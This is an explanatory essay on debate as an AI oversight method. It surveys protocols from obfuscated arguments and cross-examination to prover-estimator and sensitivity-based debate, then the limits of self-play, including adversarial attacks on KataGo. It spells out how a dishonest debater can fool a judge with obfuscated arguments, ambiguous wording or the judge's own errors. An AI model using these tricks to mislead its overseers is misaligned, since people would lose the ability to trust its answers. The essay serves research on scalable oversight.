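The difficulty appeared in debates between people. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* how pairs of people debated short physics puzzles at OpenAI in 2019. One puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, the other defended a wrong one, and a judge who found the puzzle confusing had ten minutes to decide. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

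At first, dishonest debaters got away with lying by dodging questions and changing the subject. Under the stricter rules introduced in response, each debater breaks the answer into a few claims, the opponent objects to some of them, and the next round covers only one objection.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a trick that still worked under these rules. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that had to contain an error, although neither debater could tell where. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every physics question they had been studying.

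Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She picks a number *X* and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than *X* and none larger. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he doesn't know which. If he could reliably tell, he could keep narrowing the range until he had factored the number, and nobody has published a fast way to do that. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, but she can keep splitting whichever range Bob disputes, and the debate will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor.

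Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular lie would work, because Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is notoriously hard. But they also give a recipe that works for any false claim *F*. Alice picks a statement *A* that seems as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if *A* is true and the first if *A* is false. Alice then splits each claim in the same way, using a new statement each time. After 20 rounds, she has about a million claims (2²⁰), of which exactly one is false, and all are equally suspect. If Bob picks one at random, he finds the error in about one debate in a million.

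The judge can't distrust arguments just because they are long, since honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano laid out honest arguments for two of the physics puzzles, and each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 60 independent claims should be only 55% sure that they are all true. So when Bob says that a true argument probably has a mistake somewhere, he sounds just like an honest debater responding to an obfuscated argument.

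One reader of their post suggested that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's suspicion often comes from having solved many similar problems, and such a suspicion is hard to justify to a judge step by step.

Because of this, the 2018 theorem does not carry over to real debaters. The lie still loses under optimal play, since the false claim has a refutation, but optimal play requires Bob to find the one false claim in a million. In the earlier example with prime numbers, Bob won because he knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted. Without that knowledge, he can only guess, and the best strategy Alice can actually carry out may be to lie.

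For debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for problems in a class called MA. These are problems where someone can write out a complete proof of manageable length and a judge can check it using some random choices. They had hoped debate would also work for arguments too large for anyone to write out. They thought a developer should trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not make its conclusion wrong. Later protocols have used both ideas.

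### Cross-examination

Before the researchers met obfuscated arguments, they had dealt with a different trick, the use of ambiguous words. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says that three of them are no greater than 5 and that two are "between 5 and 10". If Bob disputes the second claim, she says she meant to include 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If he objects that she has counted 5 twice, she says she meant to exclude it.

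In cross-examination, the developer saves a copy of Alice when she makes a statement. Bob can later ask that copy what she meant and show the judge its answer. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't tailor its answer to what has been argued since. Bob attacks the addition if the answer includes 5 and the count if it excludes 5. If the copy gives different answers when he repeats the question, he shows the judge the contradiction.

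This is easy with language models, because the developer can run the model again with the later messages removed. People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues proposed having debaters work in pairs. One partner sees only the early part of the debate, leaves the room, and returns to answer the question.

In theory, cross-examination lets debate settle every problem in NEXP, a class at least as large as PSPACE. A "yes" answer may need an exponentially long proof. Alice can't describe such a proof to the judge, but her saved copies can answer questions about any part of it, and Bob can catch them if the parts are inconsistent.

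The proof again gives both debaters unlimited computing power. It also assumes that Bob knows how Alice's copies will answer, which is reasonable if the debaters are copies of each other. Cross-examination forces Alice to commit to one argument, but it doesn't show Bob where that argument goes wrong. A debater defending an obfuscated argument can answer every question clearly and consistently.

### Writing out every step

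Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras used small arguments in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Their protocols are "doubly efficient" because the honest debater and the judge both need only limited effort. The honest debater does little more work than it takes to solve the problem, and wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

In the simplest version, as in the debate described earlier, Alice writes out every step behind her answer and the judge checks only the step that Bob says is wrong. Here, some of the steps are human judgements.

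If the answer is false, at least one step is wrong, and Bob can find it by checking the steps one at a time. Extra computing power doesn't help Alice, because each step is short enough to check by itself. For a computation of *T* steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about *T* log *T*. The number of questions for human judges doesn't depend on the length of the computation.

This assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. For cases where they disagree, the paper gives the example of a model reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, the developer asks a sample of people. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

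But Alice could make many errors too small for a survey to detect. Suppose a plan succeeds only if it passes 1,000 independent checks, each with a 0.1% chance of failing. The plan has a 37% chance of success. If Alice puts each risk at zero, each estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, but she can claim that success is certain.

To prevent this, the theorem covers only computations that don't magnify small errors too much. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most a small amount, the probability of the final answer can change by at most *K* times that amount. The judge then needs a number of human answers proportional to *K*². In the example with 1,000 checks, *K* is about 1,000, so the judge would do better to check everything. The protocol saves work only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps.

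Even when *K* is 1, the sample is enormous. The judge has to detect an error of one part in 600, and with the constants in the published protocol this takes about 20 million human answers to the disputed question. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise this further. The theorem establishes how the cost grows, which is different from offering a practical budget. (The researchers also checked a version of this theorem in Lean.)

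The main restriction is that Alice must be able to write down a complete argument that people could check. For example, a programmer would have to document every part of the code in advance, including parts nobody would question. An AI system may also know things for which no such argument exists. Barnes and Christiano had earlier noted that if debaters can write out the whole proof, a developer could run a model trained to imitate a human checker over every step. Doubly-efficient debate has the advantage that a real person can settle the one step in dispute.

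### Betting on where the error is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, first released in 2025, uses robust arguments instead. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each combination of them is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a sub-claim and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that sub-claim, and a human judge settles the last one.

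Suppose Alice's conclusion needs ten sub-claims to be true. Both debaters know that exactly one is false, but neither knows which. Bob says that the conclusion is certainly false and gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice bets that 90% is too low for one of them, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points otherwise. Her average gain is zero because she doesn't know which sub-claim is false, so an obfuscated argument no longer helps her.

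Suppose instead that all ten sub-claims are true, but Bob gives the same probabilities to deny Alice's conclusion. She can pick any sub-claim, bet that 90% is too low, and gain 0.1 points. If the argument had 1,000 essential sub-claims, Bob could put each at 99.9%, and she would gain only 0.001 points. By dividing his error among many sub-claims, Bob could deny a true conclusion while losing almost no points.

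The protocol therefore needs stable arguments. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρ* × *ε* chance of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten of its sub-claims to be right has *ρ* = 10. If an argument needs a majority of studies to support its conclusion, and two thirds do, it has *ρ* = 4.

If Alice is honest and has a stable argument whose sub-claims she can answer, she is guaranteed an average score of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) against any Bob, where *d* is the number of rounds. If she often answers falsely, there is a Bob with only moderately more computing power who keeps her average well below that. This second guarantee holds even if her argument is unstable, although the instability can make a true answer lose.

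This implies that Alice answers nearly all questions correctly in every Stackelberg equilibrium in which she is the leader. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a strategy, and the other player sees it and makes the best reply. The leader chooses the strategy that gives her the best outcome after that reply.

The conditions are demanding. A guarantee of more than 95% correct answers with *ρ* = 4 and five rounds requires Alice to have suitable arguments for all but about 2.4 questions in a million, and the debaters to be within 0.0000024 points of an exact equilibrium. The bound on Bob's computing power grows as 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each step. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims, so each step can have only a few sub-claims.

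The proof also shows that a good Bob exists and puts an upper limit on his size, but it doesn't give developers a usable way to build him. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities using the true answers, which developers don't have.

The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper appeared in July 2026 with them as co-authors.

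### Random checks on robust arguments

In October 2026, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The protocol covers the same kinds of problem as prover-estimator debate.

Their main example is a claim that is true if a majority of the relevant papers are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them, two thirds, support the claim. If there is actually no majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 papers on her list are wrongly included. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, knowing nothing about the papers, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, slightly better than one in four, of picking a wrongly included one.

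Checking a paper may itself require an argument, so Alice breaks the sub-claim that Bob picked into further sub-claims, and he picks one of those at random. They continue to a fixed depth, where a human judge settles the last sub-claim. If Bob has picked a false sub-claim, at least one of the sub-claims supporting it must also be false, so his chance of picking a false one again is at least one in four. At depth 5, his chance of reaching a false statement at the bottom is at least (1/4)⁵, or one in 1,024.

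| Depth | Chance that one run catches the lie | Runs for a 99% chance of catching it | Sub-claims at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 1 in 4 | 17 | 99 |
| 2 | at least 1 in 16 | 72 | 9,801 |
| 3 | at least 1 in 64 | 293 | 970,299 |
| 5 | at least 1 in 1,024 | about 4,700 | about 9.5 billion |

So on the order of 4⁵ = 1,024 runs can replace a search through 99⁵ sub-claims.

This works only if a false conclusion requires many false sub-claims. Suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support her, when only 49 do. Only one paper on her list doesn't support her, so Bob has a one in 50 chance of picking it. If the argument is five levels deep and every step is equally fragile, he would need on the order of 50⁵ runs, or about 312 million. The rules therefore let Bob point out that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she then loses immediately.

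The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. Each sub-claim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. With 66 supporting papers, it takes 17 errors to reverse the conclusion, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, and the total is about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, one error is enough, so each gets a weight of 1 and the total is 50.

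Bob picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the false sub-claims have a combined weight of at least 1. If the combined weight of all the sub-claims is at most *ρ*, he then has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of picking a false one.

A true claim can fail the sensitivity test too. If exactly 50 papers support the claim, Alice is right, but she loses if she gives the honest count. If she exaggerates the count to 66, she passes the test, and a single check catches her only 16 times in 66. So when she has no robust argument for a true answer, the rules can reward her for supporting it with false statements, at least until the developer repeats the check. The guarantee of honesty applies only when she has a robust argument.

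### Why a dominant strategy is better

When Alice does have such arguments, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that it does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the opponent does. If the original claim is true, an honest Alice wins against every Bob. If it is false, Bob can catch any Alice with the same method of random checking, given enough runs.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how this differs from a Stackelberg equilibrium. If Alice has to reveal her move first, Bob can always beat it, but no single move beats all of hers. In prover-estimator debate, Bob has a good reply to each way that Alice might lie, but the right reply can depend on her strategy in a complicated way. If she changes how she lies, he may have to work out a new reply from scratch. In the 2026 protocol, he doesn't have to know how she lies.

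A dominant strategy also reduces the danger from weak opponents. An honest Alice with robust arguments already wins every run, so no lie can win more often. (Against a Bob who never checks anything, however, lying works just as well.)

The new guarantee also holds for each question separately. Prover-estimator debate guarantees correct answers only on average over a collection of questions, so Alice could always be wrong about a small group of them. The 2026 protocol gives Bob an efficient way to catch any false answer. Its designers also expect training to be more stable when honesty is dominant.

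But the advantage of honesty in any single run can be tiny. At depth 5, an honest Alice wins every time, while a lying Alice may win 1,023 times out of 1,024. A developer who rewarded each run separately would then barely penalize her for lying. To make lying clearly worse for her than honesty, the developer would have to judge her on a large batch of runs.

### Could a better protocol need fewer checks?

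Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen prove that the number of checks can't be much lower without further assumptions. Suppose an argument has depth *d*, each step has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, and all the questions at the bottom are different. Then any method that gives the right verdict with high probability must ask at least on the order of *ρ*^*d* of those questions. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 5, a method that is right 99% of the time must ask at least 1,004.

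The proof compares two sets of human answers that differ only at a few well-hidden places. Alice's conclusion is true under the first set and false under the second. The two cases look identical until somebody asks about one of those places. Each question adds at most one chance in *ρ*^*d* of finding a difference, so nobody can reliably tell the cases apart by asking a few questions. This holds even if Bob is honest, helps the judge and can see Alice's whole argument.

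The bound is consistent with the small number of human questions in doubly-efficient debate, because it also counts the questions that Bob answers for himself by predicting what a person would say. The judge asks very few questions there, but Bob may have to go through the entire argument.

Researchers could do better only by using something besides people's answers. In some mathematical problems, a judge can use the formula that produces the answers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes this as implausible for human judgement, since it would mean more or less reading the code that a person runs on.

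Bob's task in the 2026 protocol is very mechanical, and Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that a second debater is sometimes unnecessary. In their protocols, a single AI system proves its answer to a judge, who spot-checks a few of the human judgements behind it. If changing any small fraction *ε* of the judgements would leave the answer the same, the judge needs only about 1/*ε* checks in the most efficient version. They argue that developers could often make a task this robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people. They want to avoid debate partly because it needs two systems of equal ability. That is a fair objection to placing hope in self-play, though doubly-efficient debate protects an honest debater with limited computing power even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power.

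### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict. This number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

Their February 2026 paper also shows that the judge can't read many fewer bits than this. Depending on its value, each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two places to look next, so a judge who reads *k* bits can reach fewer than 2^*k* places. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which requires reading at least 20 bits. Randomly choosing which bits to read can reduce this number by at most about three.

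These figures again assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which step to point to. If his computing power were limited, he couldn't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, even though the judge would still need only a few bits to confirm it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether such short verdicts are possible when the debaters have limited computing power.

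### What the theorems take for granted

All these results treat the human judge as an oracle, a source that answers every query correctly. The 2023 protocol allows people to disagree, but treats the distribution of their answers as the standard of correctness.

Small errors by the judge can undo the guarantees. Suppose a judge in the 2026 protocol wrongly rules against Alice on 1% of the true statements at the bottom of the debate. In a batch of 4,700 runs at depth 5, an honest Alice would lose about 47, while a liar who is caught as rarely as the theorem allows would lose about 52. A developer who rejected any answer that lost a single run would reject nearly every true one, and the difference between 47 and 52 could easily be chance. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, recognises systematic human error as a weak point of debate, and Irving has proposed letting Bob replace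 a small fraction of the judge's answers to address it.

The theorems also assume that suitable arguments exist and that the debaters can find them. A conclusion drawn from many independent studies may be robust, but a mathematical proof usually isn't, because one false step can ruin it. "Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" suggests having a computer check such proofs in Lean. Many decisions fall between these cases, and nobody knows whether they have robust arguments. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no argument that is small or robust enough.

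The rule for combining sub-claims must also be right. In the example with 99 papers, everyone accepts that the claim is true if most of the papers are correct and support it. If the judge instead counted every published paper, correct or not, and the whole field had made the same mistake, the random checks could confirm each citation and still lead to a false conclusion.

Finally, even if a theorem shows that a winning strategy exists and needs only a reasonable amount of computation, a developer still has to produce debaters that use it. Bob's part in the 2026 protocol is simple enough to write as a program, but Alice has to learn to build robust arguments and answer every sub-claim in them correctly. In prover-estimator debate, Bob also has to learn probabilities that Alice can't exploit. Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails*, described in its subtitle as a study of "incentive misalignment",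 reports the first attempt to train language models on that protocol from start to finish.

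## Can self-play training find optimal play, as in Go, chess and poker?

Self-play has produced superhuman programs for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and a related method has come very close to optimal play in one form of poker. But a program can be superhuman without being close to optimal. Researchers beat one of the strongest Go programs in 97% of games with a program so weak that it loses to amateurs. If self-play leaves debaters with similar blind spots, they will let some lies go unpunished.

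### Go as a debate

Irving and colleagues point out that a game of Go can be seen as a debate in which the moves are the debaters' statements and the rules of Go serve as the judge. Suppose a novice asks AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by self-play, for the best move in a position. The novice can't tell whether the suggested move is any good, but can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, then ask the first copy to answer that, and so on until the game ends. Then the novice only has to count the score.

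Self-play also gives each player tasks of about the right difficulty. At the start, both debaters argue almost at random, so Alice only has to be slightly better than random to beat Bob. As she improves, he has to improve too in order to win. Nobody has to supply a stronger opponent or a collection of good arguments.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, given only the rules, used self-play to go from random play to a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

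### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Training repeats the following steps.

1. **Search.** The program explores possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search. It spends most of its effort on moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions so far, and uses the network's estimates to score the positions it reaches.
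2. **Play.** It chooses a move according to how often the search visited each one. The same network plays both sides.
3. **Score.** When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
4. **Train.** The program adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the results of the search, and its estimates of who will win come closer to what happened.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search finds that the first move loses a group of stones five moves later, and makes 560 of its 800 visits to the third move. Training then shifts the network's probability for the third move from 10% towards 70%. The next search in a similar position starts from this better guess and can use its visits to look for something subtler.

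The search only roughly approximates backward induction. It samples a small part of a tree that is far too large to explore fully, so it can miss important moves. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites Zhou and Riis's argument that programs of this kind may become champions without becoming true experts, especially in games where both players have the same moves available.

Nim is the best-known game of this type. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With heaps of 1, 2 and 3, the player to move loses against optimal play. With heaps of 1, 2 and 4, the player to move can win by taking one counter from the heap of 4. A single counter changes the result, just as flipping one switch changes whether the number of switches turned on is even. A network that judges positions by their similarity to others will struggle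 with Nim.

### Poker and the distance from optimal play

Poker players can't see each other's cards, and a predictable player gives away what they are holding. An optimal strategy therefore usually has to be mixed, meaning that it chooses between moves at random.

Suppose there is £100 in the pot, and Alice is equally likely to hold a winning hand or a losing one. Bob doesn't know which. Alice can bet £100, and Bob must then either match the bet or give up the pot. If she doesn't bet, the better hand takes the pot. Alice should always bet with a winning hand, but she must decide how often to bluff with a losing one.

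| How often Alice bluffs with a losing hand | Bob's best reply to a bet | Alice's average result | Shortfall from the best she can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | give up the pot | £50 | £25 |
| half the time | either | £75 | £0 |
| always | match the bet | £50 | £25 |

The last column shows the exploitability of Alice's strategy, which is how far her average result against a best response falls below the minimax value of the game. An optimal strategy has an exploitability of zero, so this number measures how far a player is from optimal play, however well they do against ordinary opponents.

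Optimal play in poker includes bluffing, so a zero-sum game with hidden information can reward deception even when played optimally. In debate, both players see every statement. But Irving and colleagues note that limited computing power makes even chess and Go somewhat like hidden-information games, because neither player knows what the other has worked out. This is partly why they suggested letting debaters see each other's activations.

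Poker programs can learn optimal play by regret minimisation. A player's regret is how much more they would have earned by always choosing the single option that was best in hindsight. Suppose Alice has had ten losing hands and never bluffed, and Bob would have given up the pot in eight of them. Bluffing every time would have earned her £800 and lost her £200, so her regret for not bluffing is £600, and the program makes her bluff more often. If both players' average regret per game falls to zero, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

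Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, used a method of this kind, CFR+, on a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Their strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 big blinds per thousand games, which is the average amount an opponent would win by knowing the whole strategy and always making the best reply. (The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets.) Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved".

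In larger games, nobody can calculate exploitability exactly. Researchers instead freeze a program and train a new opponent to beat it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this with Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker. The new opponents gained an average of about 1 unit per round against a version of Solly with only 10,000 steps of training, but only about 0.25 against later versions. Solly had become harder to exploit, but these figures are only lower bounds on exploitability, because a better opponent might gain more.

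### Learners that go round in circles

Regret minimisation comes with a guarantee about a program's average play over training, which can be very different from how it plays at the end. In the game of matching pennies, for example, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they don't. The only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

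Suppose that in each round, both players make the best reply to the other's previous choice.

| Round | Alice | Bob | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | Alice |
| 2 | heads | tails | Bob |
| 3 | tails | tails | Alice |
| 4 | tails | heads | Bob |
| 5 | heads | heads | Alice |

Round 5 is the same as round 1, so the players repeat this cycle forever. Over each cycle, neither could have done better with a fixed choice, and both show heads half the time, so their average play is optimal. But if we stop the game at any point and keep Alice's latest strategy, we have a player who always shows the same side and loses every round to an opponent who notices.

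Making smaller changes doesn't necessarily help. Let *x* be how far Alice's probability of heads is above one half, and let *y* be the same for Bob. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, Alice's average score is 4*xy*. To raise it, she moves *x* in the direction of *y*, while Bob moves *y* away from *x*. If they adjust at the same time, with a step size *s*:

new *x* = *x* + *sy*

new *y* = *y* − *sx*

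The equilibrium is at *x* = *y* = 0. Squaring and adding the two equations shows that each step multiplies *x*² + *y*² by 1 + *s*², so the players move away from the equilibrium as they circle it. With *s* = 0.1, they go around the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, and their distance from it doubles about every 140 steps.

A poker program can play its average strategy from training by storing how often it has chosen each option at each decision. With neural networks, developers usually keep the last version. Averaging the weights of many networks doesn't generally average their behaviour, so a developer who wanted average play would have to save many versions and pick one at random for each debate, or train a new network to imitate the mixture.

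*GARIP* (2026) tries to improve the final network itself, using a running average of earlier play as a moving reference. In one of its test games, which didn't produce cycles, plain self-play worked better. New opponents trained to beat the final network won 25% of games when it came from plain self-play and 43% when it came from the modified version. The right training method therefore depends on whether the game produces cycles, and nobody has shown in general whether debate does.

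Irving and colleagues feared a cycle in which debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a liar. Its cause is slightly different from that of the cycle in matching pennies, where players change strategy in response to their opponent. The debaters would lose a skill because training had stopped rewarding it.

Suppose such a cycle lasts 1,000 training steps, with the debaters honest for 900 and lying for 100. Averaged over the cycle, the debaters lie 10% of the time, but the last network might always tell the truth or always lie, depending on when training stops. A debater from an honest stretch would also have lost some of its ability to challenge lies, which matters if training later resumes.

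One remedy is to train debaters against a pool of opponents from earlier in the run, so that they keep facing liars. The first version of AlphaGo used such a pool, but later versions succeeded without one. Irving and colleagues warn that pools aren't guaranteed to prevent cycles. Researchers can at least look for cycles by having each saved version of a debater argue against earlier ones.

### The weak program that beats KataGo

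Self-play seemed to have worked extremely well in Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this by attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns in much the same way as AlphaZero and had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor.

The attackers trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because it was meant to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

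The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Its training used only 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to stop KataGo passing too early, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. They repeated the training and got a second adversary with a different trick. This one used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training, and it also beat KataGo when KataGo searched ahead.

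| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games | The second adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. When it searches 10 million, it takes more than an hour to choose a move, even on a powerful home computer.

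The adversary wins by letting KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounding the group and capturing it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

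But the adversary is a poor Go player. Amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had expected such cycles to become rare among very strong players.

An optimal Go player wins at least half its games against anyone, provided the players take each colour equally often. A player who wins only 2.7% against some opponent is therefore at least 47 percentage points from optimal, out of a possible 50. KataGo's results against copies of itself could not have revealed this gap, because a program wins half its games against an equal. Both copies also misjudged rings in the same way, so neither learned to attack or defend them.

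Recent games between people and programs show the same contrast. In July 2026, the Korean champion Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo two games to one, according to 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026). Shin had a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points, and said after winning the second game that he had at one stage expected to lose, as reported in 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). A month later, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing stupidly, even after giving them a nine-stone head start, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His claim agrees with the findings of the KataGo experiments.

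### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a version searching only 32 positions per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo learned to beat the adversary. The third was a new Go program that they trained with a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the original type caused the weakness. They trained new adversaries against all three.

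| Defence | New attack | Adversary wins | Positions the defender searches per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| training on ring positions, to December 2023 | makes KataGo give away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| training on ring positions, to May 2024 | a larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| nine rounds of attack and defence | a ring around a very small group | 42% | 65,536 |
| nine rounds of attack and defence | a long ring, by a newly trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
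| different type of network | a ring on a crowded board | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained adversary that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when its opponent searched 4,096 positions per move. Defending against any particular attack was also fairly easy. But the programs had to learn about each variation of the ring separately, whereas people see the variations as nearly the same and can easily defend against all of them.

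The nine rounds are the most relevant to debate because they are a deliberate search for weaknesses followed by training to remove them. By the end, the defender could beat every earlier adversary, and a developer who tested it only against those would have thought it was nearly secure. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them.

Because a different type of network had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. An opponent that is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way may give a program little reason to explore unusual moves. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods developed for games with hidden information, such as Stratego. Neither approach has been tested as a fix for KataGo.

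### How debate differs from Go and poker

Debate shares an advantage with these games because it is also zero-sum. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) predicts that self-play will produce superhuman players in two-player zero-sum games, given enough computing power and a large enough network. By contrast, if one model sets problems for another to solve, a sufficiently intelligent problem-setter can maximise its reward in ways that teach the solver nothing useful. Debaters avoid this problem because their rewards are opposed. But debate lacks several things that help self-play in Go and poker.

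Go's rules determine the winner without error, so a stronger player is better at the game we wanted it to learn. Because a debate judge can be wrong, a stronger debater may be better at finding the truth or better at finding the judge's errors, and training rewards both equally. If the judge makes serious errors, training to optimal play could do more harm than stopping early.

Debate also has far more possible moves. A Go player chooses from at most 361 points on the board, or passes. If a debater can use 50,000 different words, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible sequences of 100 words. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but the debater still has to find the few good ones, and it can't learn from a move it never tries.

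AlphaZero can score a finished game almost instantly. If a person took ten minutes to judge each debate, a million debates would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. A model trained to imitate people's verdicts would be faster, and Irving and colleagues argue that it can be weaker than the debaters and need less data, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. But the debaters would then learn to get favorable verdicts from the model, and a search as thorough as AlphaZero's would find many of the cases where the model's verdicts differ from a person's.

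A Go program also plays the same game every time, whereas a debater faces new questions. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that AlphaZero used one design for three games, but a network trained for chess can't play Go well. Language models start with much broader knowledge, so the comparison may be too pessimistic. Still, near-optimal play on the training questions wouldn't guarantee near-optimal play on others.

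Finally, nobody has a good way to measure a debater's exploitability. A developer could copy the KataGo experiment by freezing a debater and training a new opponent against it. If the new opponent wins 70% of debates, it may have found flaws that the frozen debater missed, or it may have learned to fool the judge. To tell which, the developer would need to know the right answers, but debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

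If the new opponent wins only half its debates, that doesn't prove optimal play either. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before their attack.

### Learning to play with 10⁴⁷⁰ possible moves

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies whether regret minimisation can work in games with a very large number of moves. Ordinary methods keep a running score for every possible move, which is impossible if the moves are all the sentences of a language. The researchers instead assume that the player can consult an oracle, an idealised procedure that instantly finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. In practice, a language model would have to serve as the oracle.

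An oracle that always gives the exact best reply isn't enough to keep regret low. In matching pennies, suppose Bob has shown heads 50 times and tails 49 times. The oracle's best reply is heads, so Alice shows heads. If Bob knows how she chooses, he can predict this and show tails, and he can win every round this way. Always showing the same side would have won Alice about half the rounds, so her regret keeps growing. In large games without special structure, no efficient method with this oracle can in general keep regret below roughly the square root of the number of moves, which here is 10²³⁵.

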